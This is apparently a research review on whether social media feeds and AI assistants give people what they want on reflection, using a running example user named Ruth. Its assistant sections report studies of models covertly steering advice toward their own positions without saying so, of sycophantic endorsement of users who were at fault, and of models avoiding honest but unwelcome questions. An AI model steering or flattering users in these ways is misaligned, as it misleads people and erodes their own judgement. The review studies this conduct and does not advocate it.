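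The rankers were meant to reduce hostility between supporters of different parties, and on average they did so slightly. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The rankers also reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit and increased it on X, in each case by less than half a minute a day. They had no detectable effect on well-being.

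People's reported experience of the platforms got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the decline came from two rankers, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that news can be upsetting, that people may dislike having their assumptions contradicted, and that these rankers may have removed posts people valued. Ruth, for example, might have seen a senator's post about the budget vote instead of a friend's.

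The index of experience combined four questions about the previous two weeks. In three of them, people were asked whether they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful or come across something that affected them badly. In the fourth, they were asked whether they had seen anything "bad for the world", which is a judgement about everybody's feed. A lower score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people got less of what they wanted for themselves.

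The rankers were not trying to give each user what they wanted, so it would be unfair to call the lower score a failure to understand users. Stray and colleagues present reduced hostility as a benefit to society and acknowledge that it may have some downsides for users. This justification is easier to defend than presenting the same posts to Ruth as her own considered choice. The experiment had a control group and far more participants than the trials of Compass and Bonsai, so its small effects are better established than the large effects found in those trials.

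### Letting users set the weights

MySky, which grew out of the Challenge, combines researchers' ideas of quality with users' control. According to DiResta and Kramer, users adjust it with sliders instead of written descriptions. One set controls where posts come from: accounts the user follows, posts those accounts liked, authors and topics the user has liked, and posts popular across Bluesky. Raising one slider lowers the others, so the user has to decide what matters most. Other sliders control how much the ranking depends on predicted engagement, how constructive a post is, and politics. Separate settings limit repeated authors and topics.

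The Berkeley and Georgetown team that runs the project decided what "constructive" means. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (2026) explains that an angry post can qualify if it helps people relate to each other across a disagreement, but not if it only provokes more reactions. This is an external standard, much like those in the Challenge, but Ruth can see it and turn it down. DiResta and Kramer's article argues that no algorithm is free of values, and MySky's makers don't claim to have found the right values.

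The sliders suit some of Ruth's wants better than others. She can reduce the politics in her feed in a few seconds, without writing a sentence that might embarrass her. But she will see pottery mainly if she follows potters, has liked pottery before or happens upon a popular post about it. After two years of watching clips and neglecting her wheel, she would have given MySky little evidence that she wants pottery, whereas in Bonsai she could just type the word.

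Stray (2026) writes in *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms* that the feed has to be something people want to use. In *GreenEarth is now MySky*, Stray (2026) reports that more than 60,000 people a day were using it by late August. This is good evidence that a feed with visible controls can attract a following. But daily use is a measure of engagement, so it can't show that MySky gives people what they want on reflection. It also doesn't show how many users move the sliders and how many keep the settings they started with.

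### Pleased with the feed, or with having built it

People may like a feed they designed for several reasons. It may give them what they want. It may follow their instructions well, which is satisfying even if the instructions were poor. Or they may enjoy being in charge, as did Compass users, who rated their control over their feeds highly.

Suppose Ruth asks Bonsai for serious political news because her colleague reads it. The feed brings her excellent reports, which impress her and give her something to talk about at the office. She would truthfully tell an interviewer that she was satisfied. Her satisfaction is good evidence that Bonsai understood her description, but weak evidence that she wanted serious news for herself. If she had asked for pottery instead, she might have missed her usual clips and been less satisfied, even though that feed matched her considered preference better.

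Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge hadn't built their feeds and didn't know how they worked, so they couldn't have liked a feed for being their own work. Researchers could get some of the same protection when testing personal feeds. They could ask Ruth to describe the feed she wants and the feed that somebody she respects would want for her, then build both and switch between them every week or two without telling her which was running. She might sometimes guess, but she would have less reason to praise a feed just because she had asked for it.

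If Ruth was happier with the first feed and kept returning to it, that would suggest she had described something she wanted for herself. If she liked both equally, she might share the other person's standard, or the descriptions might have been too similar to tell apart. The trial would also have to last beyond the first few weeks. Ruth was probably just as enthusiastic when she bought the wheel, and an 11-day study can't show whether her enjoyment of a new pottery feed would last.

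## Tests of language models that infer or advise

Bonsai and Compass used language models to turn Ruth's typed preferences into a feed. An assistant often has less information about what she wants. If Ruth asks how to spend a free evening, she may not mention clips, politics or pottery, so the answer depends on what the company's software has stored about her and on what the model's training rewarded as good advice.

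### How an assistant forms a picture of a user

A language model writes each reply from the text it receives and from patterns it learned in training. It keeps no record of Ruth between conversations, so other software has to supply any information about her. The simplest method is to include what she said earlier in the conversation. The software can also save short notes, usually called memories, such as "owns a pottery wheel", and add them to later conversations. If it has saved hundreds of notes, a retrieval program can select the ones most similar to her latest question. A model can also condense her history into a written profile.

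When an assistant saves a note about what a user wants, it can easily leave out evidence of whose standard the user was applying. Suppose Ruth writes, "My colleague couldn't believe I'd missed the budget vote, so I suppose I should follow politics more." The saved note might be "wants to follow political news". In later conversations, the assistant will have no record that her colleague's reaction prompted this.

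External standards can also come from the model itself. Its training material includes the judgements of raters and rule-writers, as well as plenty of published advice about how people ought to spend their time. After training, a model may also have its own position, at least in the sense that it usually picks the same side of a question when forced to choose.

### Inferring personality from preferences

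An assistant could save space by storing a description of Ruth's personality instead of every preference she has mentioned. *Can LLMs Discern the Traits Influencing Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea with PACIFIC, a dataset of 1,200 statements of preference on 20 topics, including travel and home cooking. The researchers linked the statements to the "Big Five" personality traits: openness to new experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety). For example, someone who prefers routine is low in openness, and someone who would happily risk a 45-minute flight connection is low in neuroticism.

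The researchers asked Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, to infer the traits behind 200 sampled preferences. It was right 54.5 per cent of the time overall, but only 0 to 40 per cent for traits at the low end. A model that always recognised the right trait and placed the person at its high end would have scored 50 per cent. Gemma scored 85.69 per cent when it judged possible answers to a question, such as reserving a comfortable seat at a festival, rather than a user's statements.

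Zhao and colleagues blame social desirability bias. They argue that training on human ratings makes a model favour socially approved readings, so it treats a low score on openness or agreeableness as a criticism of the user. Describing an option doesn't criticise anyone, which would explain the higher score for answers. If they are right, an assistant could record a user as keen on novelty, and recommend accordingly, even after the user plainly said they like routine.

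This account is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. A direct test would compare the same model before and after training on ratings. The preferences and the answers were also different kinds of text, so something other than politeness might explain the gap. One passage in the paper also contradicts the reported figures, stating that inference was more reliable from preferences than from answers.

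*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) comes closer to measuring the bias. The researchers assign a model a persona with known traits and have it fill in a personality questionnaire, either honestly or to make a good impression. Because they chose the traits, they can measure how far the answers move in a flattering direction. But this tests how a model answers as a person, while an assistant has to interpret what a person says.

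In another test, Zhao and colleagues gave Gemma five statements reflecting the relevant trait and asked which of four options the person would choose. Gemma chose correctly 74.5 per cent of the time for people at the low ends of the traits and 51.5 per cent for people at the high ends, which isn't the effect one would expect from the bias. Two larger models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini, chose correctly 99.25 and 97.5 per cent of the time, with little difference between the two ends. The paper reports the trait-inference test only for Gemma, so that result may not apply to stronger models.

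Choosing which statements to supply was harder. With five statements about a mixture of traits, Gemini's accuracy fell to 61.5 per cent and Gemma's to 29.25, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Using a standard retrieval program to choose the statements raised Gemma's accuracy only slightly, because the program selected statements on similar subjects even when they reflected a different trait. If Ruth asked about a weekend away, the program might find her notes on hotels and miss her note about hating crowds.

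All of these results come from invented users. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the preferences and the possible answers. Human annotators accepted the trait labels in 95 per cent of a sample of 200. They could judge whether a statement sounded like someone who loves routine, but there were no real users to check the labels against their own preferences.

### Inferring motives from recorded activity

*Behavior Latticing* (Dora Zhao, Diyi Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested inferences about real people. The system takes screenshots while someone uses a computer, and a language model describes what the person was doing. A second model looks for patterns and tensions among each day's observations and suggests motives that might explain them. It then repeats the process with the suggestions from several days. One observation can support several conclusions, and the system can connect activities that have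 nothing obvious in common.

This could help detect external standards. Ruth's clicks show only that she reads political news, but a record of her whole week might show that she reads it on Sunday evenings, just before she sees her colleague. In the study, one participant checked his Instagram likes, his ranking in programming contests and his peers' salaries, and the system inferred that he often judged himself by external measures. He knew about all three habits but said he wouldn't have connected them.

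Nine participants gave 174 ratings, on a scale from −3 to 3, of the system's conclusions about them and of statements from an earlier method that mainly records facts and habits. The system's conclusions scored 1.17 for revealing something important about who the person was, compared with −0.37 for the earlier method. They scored lower for accuracy, at 1.30 compared with 1.72. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, but nine people are too few to rule out a real loss.

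Recognising oneself in a description is also weak evidence that the description is true. In an experiment published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave every student in a class the same personality sketch, and on average they rated its accuracy above 4 out of 5. Many people would recognise themselves in the conclusion that they plan more than they finish. Researchers could check whether conclusions are too general by mixing in ones about other participants and seeing whether people could pick out their own.

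In a second study, 12 other people rated actions that an AI agent might take for them. One participant was writing a report on AI and social media. An agent given only the task proposed an outline with sources. An agent also given her inferred motives, which included switching to social media when the work felt uncertain, proposed splitting the work into small steps with breaks. Across 140 proposals, participants rated those based on inferred motives higher for meeting their underlying needs, at 4.60 out of 7 compared with 3.84. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. Participants rated only how promising the proposals looked, and they might think differently after following them for a month.

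Some of the system's mistakes were judgements about how people should live. It inferred that cooking with friends was harming one participant's research. He agreed that the two competed for time but not that this was a problem, although the system's conclusion had made him wonder, "Is my life in disarray because I cook too much?" The researchers had instructed the model to look for tensions, which may have led it to treat an ordinary division of time as one. The system observed another participant only during her spring break, and she felt its description didn't fit her usual self.

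Dora Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and suggest letting users edit what the system proposes. Editing would help the man who likes to cook, because he knew which part he rejected. It would help Ruth less if the system told her she was neglecting her civic duties, because she already half believes it.

### Whose opinion the advice follows

A model can also influence people through advice, without first inferring anything about them. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 220 contested questions about public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions, software choices and how far to trust AI. They first made each model pick a side and treated its usual choice as its position. Then they made three kinds of request in new conversations. In the advocacy version, the user asked for the best argument for one side. In the hypothetical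 version, the user had been asked the question, leaned towards one side and wanted help thinking it through. In the advice version, the user faced the decision personally and also leaned towards one side.

Two other language models scored each reply from −4 to 4, where a positive score supports the tested model's own side. The researchers combined the scores for users who leaned in opposite directions:

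m = (score when the user leans with the model + score when the user leans against it) / 2

d = (score when the user leans with the model − score when the user leans against it) / 2

The pull of the model's own position is m, and the pull of the user's stated position is d. For example, Claude Sonnet 5's position was that people may ask a friend how much rent they pay. Its reply to a user who agreed scored 1.5, and its reply to a user who disagreed scored 2. So m is (1.5 + 2) / 2 = 1.75, and d is (1.5 − 2) / 2 = −0.25. Both users received advice that favoured the model's side, and the one who disagreed received slightly more of it. Here is that pair beside a real one from Grok 4.6 and two invented ones:

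| Pair of replies | User leans with the model | User leans against it | m | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet on asking about rent | 1.5 | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Grok on cancelling student debt | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Invented: agrees with whoever asks | 3 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Invented: favours neither side | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When asked to argue for a given side, all six models did so almost equally well whether or not it was their own. On average d was 3.87 and m was close to zero. In the hypothetical version, the models differed widely. The first three columns of figures below cover only the policy questions, where the models' own positions had the least influence, while the last covers all five subjects:

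| Model | m | d | Replies with no verdict | Critical replies that disclosed the model's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% | 1% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% | 6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% | 42% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% | 0% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly supported whatever policy the user already favoured. Grok often argued for its own side, whatever the user's view. Sonnet and Muse seldom reached a verdict, but for different reasons. When forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73 per cent of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4 per cent. Muse therefore had many more positions to disclose, but it never stated its own view in its 282 scored policy replies.

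Across all subjects, the hypothetical replies one-sidedly criticised the user's position 46 per cent of the time when the user leaned against the model's side, and 16 per cent when the user leaned with it. Both groups made the same request for help thinking something through, so the objections such a request invites can't explain the difference. In 85 per cent of the critical replies, the model did not disclose that it had a view.

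Pradhan and colleagues call this covert steering, a description that fits some replies better than others. Grok's replies on student debt all began with "No", which conceals very little, but they counted as disclosure only if Grok presented the verdict as its own view. Some criticism is also good advice. When one user wanted to stand in the aisle while the plane was still taxiing, Sonnet pointed out that the seatbelt sign was on. The user could weigh that reason and reject it, as Brown thinks good advice allows, but would find it much harder to weigh reasons that a one-sided reply left out.

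The researchers could also detect a model's position when its replies barely showed it. For the three models whose internals they could access, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier based on the numbers a model computes while processing text. On policy questions, the probe identified Ministral's own side with 88 per cent accuracy, against a baseline of 53 per cent, although Ministral's replies almost always followed the user. Altering those numbers reversed the direction of Ministral's and Qwen's replies but barely changed Muse's. A developer might alter them to reduce a model's influence on the advice it gives, although doing so at full strength garbled about half of Ministral's replies.

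The experiment measured which way replies lean, but it can't show whether they change anyone's mind, because no people received the advice. It also used only one English template for each kind of request, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Different wording or a longer conversation might produce different results. Still, the gap between 46 and 16 per cent is large enough to matter to anyone who asks an assistant for help making up their own mind.

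### Flattery that people rate highly

The opposite problem is an assistant that agrees too readily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what people said they had done or planned to do. On 3,027 requests for advice, human answers endorsed the action 39 per cent of the time, and the models' average rate was 48 percentage points higher. Even the least sycophantic model far exceeded the human rate, according to The Decoder. According to a 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, the human answers came from professional columnists and top-voted Reddit posts, so they reflect American norms and may be blunter than a friend's would be.

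The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time. One poster had left rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. The top reply on Reddit said that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o answered, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable." The models in this part of the study included GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 family, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

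Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested what such replies do. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read either a reply that approved of their behaviour or one that disapproved. One experiment also varied how human the reply sounded, and the other whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI over eight rounds. The figures below are differences on a 7-point scale between people who received approving and disapproving replies:

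| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, stated author varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The replies had about the same effect regardless of whether they sounded human or whether participants thought they came from a person or an AI. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read approving ones.

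People nevertheless rated the approving replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality and trusted their source more. In the first and third experiments, they were also 13 per cent more willing to return to that source with similar questions. Training an assistant on such ratings would teach it to flatter users.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because people often took replies that were meant to be neutral as approval. The results therefore combine the effects of flattery and criticism, and some participants may have become more willing to apologise because an AI criticised them. "Dependence" is also a strong word for participants saying, after a single conversation, that they would use the assistant again. *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* examined dependence more directly and found that learners who saw their AI tutor as more sycophantic tended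 to be more dependent on it and less autonomous. But these are correlations, and dependent learners may get on better with an agreeable tutor.

Whether an apology is the better outcome also depends on whose standard is used. The first two experiments used Reddit's, and in the third nobody outside the conflict had judged who was at fault. Someone who apologises too readily might benefit from hearing that they did nothing wrong. Cheng and colleagues have a better argument that doesn't depend on Reddit. Participants often described the approving models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when the models had only repeated the participants' own views. Those participants apparently valued an impartial opinion and believed they had received one, so the responses they rated highly fell short of their own standard.

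Counting endorsements also misses less obvious forms of flattery. The forms described in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) include leaving out an awkward concern, matching the user's confidence when the evidence doesn't justify it, and deferring to the user's judgement when the user needs a challenge. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models a choice of tasks and found a related tendency to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be helpful but unwelcome. An assistant with this tendency could steer a conversation away from whether Ruth is happy with her evenings without saying anything false.

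### What the user says and what she later endorses

A developer might respond by making an assistant set aside its own position and help users with whatever they say they want. Such an assistant would have an m of zero and a d of 4 in Pradhan and colleagues' terms. But d measures only how closely a reply follows the position the user states, and neither number measures how well the reply serves what the user wants.

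Suppose that on Thursday night, after ruining three bowls, Ruth tells such an assistant that she is inclined to sell her pottery wheel. It gives her an excellent case for selling, but it would have argued just as well for keeping the wheel if she had asked on Sunday, when she was leaning that way. Both replies follow what she said, but on Thursday she might have sold the wheel because of a mood. The assistant would also help her plan an hour of political reading every evening if she asked just after her colleague had made her feel ignorant.

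Objecting to everything Ruth says isn't much better. Sonnet often began by offering to "pressure-test" a view, which could help her notice that she was repeating her colleague's reasons. But in the published examples on social conventions, both users ended up agreeing with the model after the test. A question such as "Would you still want to follow politics if you changed jobs?" would leave more of the judgement to her, although Slovic's work suggests that asking it might also help to construct her answer.

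Learning from each user's past choices among replies can also misjudge what the user wants. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that 16 per cent of users put no weight on judged accuracy when choosing between replies, while a user at the 75th percentile gives it 1.6 times the average weight. Users also disagree about style, and 46 per cent dislike emoji. An assistant can safely stop using emoji for people who dislike them, but it shouldn't become careless with facts for the 16 per cent, who may well want correct answers but not notice errors, or may assume that every reply is correct.

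A better target might be what people endorse later. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as how far a person supports a course of events, judged by the preferences they have at the end. This would count against an assistant that talked Ruth into selling a wheel she soon missed. But on this measure alone, the feed that gave Ruth clips for a hundred evenings would score well, because by the end her tastes had changed to suit it. The result also depends on when someone asks her, since she might miss the wheel after a week and be glad of the space after a year.

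*From Weights to Words* (2026) offers a way for people to help check such predictions. The researchers inferred participants' preferences from their choices, using moral dilemmas with 450 people and films with 449. They described the inferred preferences in ordinary language and, in some versions, let participants affirm or remove them. Participants then compared summaries of their preferences and rated predictions in cases where two models disagreed. This tests whether people accept a description of themselves, which matching their clicks does not. But participants judged the descriptions during the study, when they might have been reluctant to reject one that made them look respectable.

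Researchers could test later endorsement by having an assistant predict whether Ruth will be glad in three months that she kept the wheel, and hiding the prediction from her so that it doesn't influence her. Three months later, they could ask her at a quiet time, without her colleague nearby. The assistant's predictions would have to be more accurate than predictions based only on what Ruth had said. They would also have to be more accurate than a guess that everyone will be glad to have kept up a creative hobby, since a model could score well just by predicting common ideals.

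## Deployed feeds: audits, surveys and user controls

Researchers can test a commercial feed quickly by asking people about the posts it has just chosen for them, whereas finding out whether some advice served Ruth well means waiting three months to ask her. Several platforms now ask their users similar questions and use the answers to rank posts.

### Twitter's feed in 2023

Milli and colleagues audited Twitter in February 2023 with 806 American users. Each user installed a browser extension that copied the first ten posts of their engagement-ranked feed and covered the page while it worked. The researchers also collected the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed, mixed the two sets in random order and asked about every post. Somebody who follows angry people will see angry posts in any order, so the chronological set shows how much of the anger comes from the user's own choice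 of accounts. These are the main differences between the sets, in standard deviations:

| | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political posts | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Wanting to see posts like this, all posts | +0.06 |
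| Wanting to see posts like this, political posts | −0.18 |

If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that a random post from the engagement feed was angrier than a random chronological one about 63 times in 100. A difference of 0.06 would mean people preferred the engagement feed's post about 52 times in 100. Twitter's own experiments found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. So the ranking held people's attention with posts they wanted only slightly more than chronological ones overall, and with political posts they wanted less.

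Participants in the audit said what they themselves wanted to see, which is better evidence of their wants than their opinions on what should go viral. But they also said whether each political post expressed hostility, and someone who has just called a post hostile may be reluctant to request more like it. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

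Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They took the roughly 20 posts each person had rated, scored them 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This feed was bound to do well on the ratings used to build it, so its other effects are more informative. It contained less anger and partisanship than the engagement feed, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from showing fewer posts by the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

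The small pool may explain part of this. Engagement ranking had picked about half of the posts, so there may have been few civil posts from the other side to choose from. There were also only three possible scores, so many posts tied, and the researchers broke ties at random. When they broke ties against hostile posts instead, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more posts from their own side.

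The stated-preference feed favoured views that users agreed with. If a user would rather read their own side, and still thinks so on reflection, the feed gave them what they wanted. The view that citizens ought to hear from their opponents is an external standard, which may be a good reason to change a feed but isn't evidence that the feed failed to match what the user wanted. However, we can't assume that people's ratings were reflective, since they gave about 20 in a row.

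Twitter has since become X (in July 2023), and the company has changed its ranking repeatedly, including by giving more weight to friends' replies, as Bier described in 2026. Stanford HAI's criticism of X that year suggests that the feed still treated anger as a sign of interest, but the 2023 figures don't measure how much it does so now.

### What readers tick and what they open

News apps often ask new users to tick the subjects that interest them. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, compared those ticks with clicks on one mobile news app from January to June 2026. For 77.22 per cent of the 698 users with both kinds of record, the category they opened most was one they had ticked.

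Much of that agreement would occur by chance. Replacing each user's ticks with another user's still gives a figure of 61.54 per cent. One category drew 69 per cent of all clicks on the app, so anyone who ticked it was likely to match.

Park also measured how far the whole set of ticked categories overlapped with each user's three most-opened ones:

overlap = categories in both sets / categories in either set

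If Ruth ticks politics, health and local news but mostly opens celebrity news, politics and sport, the two sets share one of five categories, so her overlap is 0.2. The average overlap was 0.228, compared with 0.161 when the ticks were shuffled. Users' profiles also gave each category a weight, and the similarity between these weights and users' clicks was a moderate 0.452, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions.

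The overlap measure makes the mismatch look larger than it is. A user who ticks six categories and reads only three of them scores 0.5, even though they read nothing outside their stated interests. Many users had also clicked very little. In the third of users with the greatest mismatch, the median user had clicked twice, and the average overlap was higher, at 0.31, among users with at least ten clicks.

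Some mismatch between ticks and clicks remains, but we can't tell from it which is the better guide. Ruth's ticks are better if she opens celebrity stories on impulse, but her clicks are better if she ticked politics with her colleague in mind. Her interests may also have changed since she ticked the boxes. The app's layout may have influenced clicks too, since 65 per cent came through headline areas, where stories are more prominent. Only 11 per cent of the clicks that Park could check were on articles in that day's personal recommendations. And a click shows that somebody opened an article, but not that they read it.

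### From one answer to a score for every video

A platform can't ask users about every video they watch, so it asks about a few and predicts the other answers. YouTube asks some viewers what they thought of a video they watched. According to a company post quoted in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), it then trains a model on their replies to "predict potential survey responses for everyone". The ranking formula can then use these predictions alongside predictions of clicks and watch time.

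Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook uses survey answers to rank videos. Each day Facebook picks some viewing sessions at random and asks, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5. Engineers reduce each answer to a yes or a no, then train a small model to predict it from the main ranking system's engagement predictions and features of the video and the user's behaviour. The model estimates the probability of a yes for any user and video, even if the user has never answered a survey. Facebook gives videos with a high probability a "modest boost" and moves those with a low probability down.

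The new model is better than the rules it replaced, though far from reliable. When it predicts that a video matches someone's interests, it is right 63.2 per cent of the time, up from 48.3. It finds 66.1 per cent of the videos that people say match their interests, up from 45.4. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent and low ones fell by 6.84 per cent. Total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent.

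If Ruth has never answered the survey, her score depends on what other people said after behaving as she does. Suppose most people who watch celebrity clips to the end say the clips match their interests. The model will probably predict the same for Ruth, and her wish to stop watching them won't affect the prediction unless it shows in her behaviour.

Meta reports that every use of the model it tried also improved retention, so we don't know what it would do with a model that made people more satisfied but less likely to come back, a result Ruth might want.

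### Who answers, and what the company asks

Most people ignore surveys in a feed, and those who answer may differ from the rest. Companies can partly correct for this by giving more weight to answers from groups that seldom reply, as Meta does.

Suppose a survey reaches 500 light viewers and 500 heavy viewers. Fifty light viewers answer, 40 of them favourably, and ten heavy viewers answer, four of them favourably. The raw answers are 73 per cent favourable. If each light viewer's answer counts for ten people and each heavy viewer's for 50, the figure drops to 60 per cent.

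This correction assumes that heavy viewers who answer the survey are like those who don't. Ruth, halfway through a run of clips at midnight, will probably swipe past it. If the people most caught up in a feed are the least likely to stop and rate it, the ten who answered will make heavy viewers look more content than they are. The survey also covers only videos the feed has already shown, so if Ruth's feed has no pottery in it, nobody will ask her about pottery.

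The company also chooses the question. Facebook and Instagram have asked whether a post was worth people's time, and Facebook has asked whether they want to see more or less like it. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Retentive Relevance*, most of whom work at Meta, propose asking whether people intend to return to the platform for similar content. Ruth could answer all of these honestly about the same celebrity clip and give very different impressions:

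| Question | Ruth's answer |
|---|---|
| Does it match your interests? | Yes, very well |
| Was it worth your time? | Not really |
| Do you want more or less like it? | More at midnight, less on Sunday |
| Do you intend to come back for similar content? | Yes, probably tomorrow |

A company can learn most about its future traffic from the last question, but Frankfurt's unwilling addict would also expect to come back. The question about time is more likely to bring out regret, though it may also lead Ruth to think about what a sensible person would say. A company can't tell from the response rate or the model's accuracy which question it should have asked, because a model that accurately predicts her answer to the wrong question would still give her the wrong feed.

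### Telling the feed directly

The controls that platforms introduced in 2025 and 2026 let users state their interests without waiting for a survey. They are built into some of the largest feeds, whereas small groups of volunteers tried Compass and Bonsai.

Instagram began testing Your Algorithm in October 2025. RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users* describes a panel where people can see the topics Instagram has inferred for them, add or remove topics and watch sample videos. Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* dates the wider release to December 2025. Facebook's version, announced in October 2026, also accepts requests in the user's own words.

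On Threads, people can write a post that begins "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of something. The effect lasted three days at launch (PPC Land, *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*) and seven days by July 2026 (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Dear Algo*). Threads also has its own control panel, listed in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*. TikTok offers topic settings and keyword filters, but tells users that turning a topic down won't remove it completely.

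On Threads, Dear Algo turns a user's request into a search rule. If Ruth writes, "Dear Algo, more pottery tutorials, fewer celebrity clips", a language model picks out what she does and doesn't want. The system matches each item to one of Threads' own tags and builds a rule such as "pottery AND tutorial AND NOT celebrity". It can apply that rule to new posts all week without interpreting her request again. In a check of 296 pairs of requests and posts, human raters agreed with the system's strictest relevance label 94 per cent of the time.

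These figures measure whether the feed followed the request. But a "Dear Algo" post can be public, so Ruth's colleague might see it. Ruth might ask for politics there and type "pottery" into Facebook's panel, which is private. A company that offered both public and private controls could compare the requests to learn how much an audience changes what people ask for.

### A list to correct

*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind Instagram's panel. A language model proposes interests from the user's recent activity, and the system drops those with fewer than three supporting events. When 393 users reviewed 7,261 of the interests it displayed, they rated about 88.5 per cent of them accurate.

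People don't always want more of what a system correctly infers they have been watching. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) reports a survey of viewers on a video platform. Over 80 per cent said that a label written by a language model closely summarised videos they had watched, but 71 per cent were strongly interested in seeing more. So at least about one in ten respondents recognised a topic without being strongly interested in more of it.

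In 41 per cent of rejections of interests on Instagram, people said they had viewed the content without being personally interested in it. In another 29 per cent, they said the interest had been a passing one. One would expect these errors from a system that infers wants from viewing, and the panel lets people correct them. But it doesn't measure how many more people saw "celebrity news" on their list, accepted that it was accurate and left it there while wishing it were not.

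If Ruth adds pottery, Instagram stores it separately from the interests it has inferred, and later inferences can't overwrite it. The system then searches for pottery videos, temporarily boosts them in the ranking and may reserve a few places near the top of the feed for them. It also counts how many pottery videos she has recently seen, so that it can limit them before they fill the feed.

Among users who watched more than ten videos after adding interests, an average of 79.6 per cent of each user's added interests brought at least one matching video the same day. In an experiment that switched off parts of the system, the parts together accounted for 33.5 percentage points of this kind of same-day delivery. Much of the rest would have arrived anyway, because the ordinary recommender sometimes shows videos on a topic, such as pottery, without a user request.

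People's reactions to what they had asked for were mixed:

| | Videos matching a declared interest | Other recommended videos |
|---|---|---|
| Share that people liked | 11.55% | 9.90% |
| Positive feedback taps per negative one | 6.44 | 2.95 |
| Skipped within three seconds | 1.6 percentage points more | – |
| Viewing time each time a video appeared | 10% less | – |

We would expect this pattern if people had asked for videos they valued but found less gripping. It could also arise if they had asked for videos they thought they should watch, liked them out of duty and moved on. Differences between the videos might also explain it. A separate check found that about 13 per cent of matched videos were off topic, and the requested videos may have been shorter. Guo and colleagues compared different videos shown to the same group of people, rather than assigning videos at random, so the figures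 can't show which explanation is right. They do show that a company judging the control by watch time alone would undervalue it.

### When the user's behaviour disagrees

Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, imagines someone who spends two weeks reading about an illness because a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring and the reader moves on, but the feed may keep recommending articles about the illness. Trattner argues that if a user explicitly removes something from their feed, the removal should hold until the user changes it, even if their later behavior conflicts with it.

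Meta's controls have only partly lasting effects. On Instagram, an added interest stays on the list but its boost is temporary, and Guo and colleagues don't say how long it lasts. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* that Facebook likewise gives new topics extra weight "for a limited period". Meta already used temporary adjustments in 2023, when it added Show More and Show Less buttons to Facebook Reels. It told users in *New Ways to Discover and Personalize Facebook Reels* (2023) that each button would change a video's ranking score "temporarily".

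Instagram fetches more videos for a declared interest when the user hasn't seen much of it lately. After an initial period, though, it does this only if the interest passes a threshold of recent views. If a user asks for pottery and then scrolls past it for weeks, pottery will stay on their list of interests, but they may get very few pottery videos.

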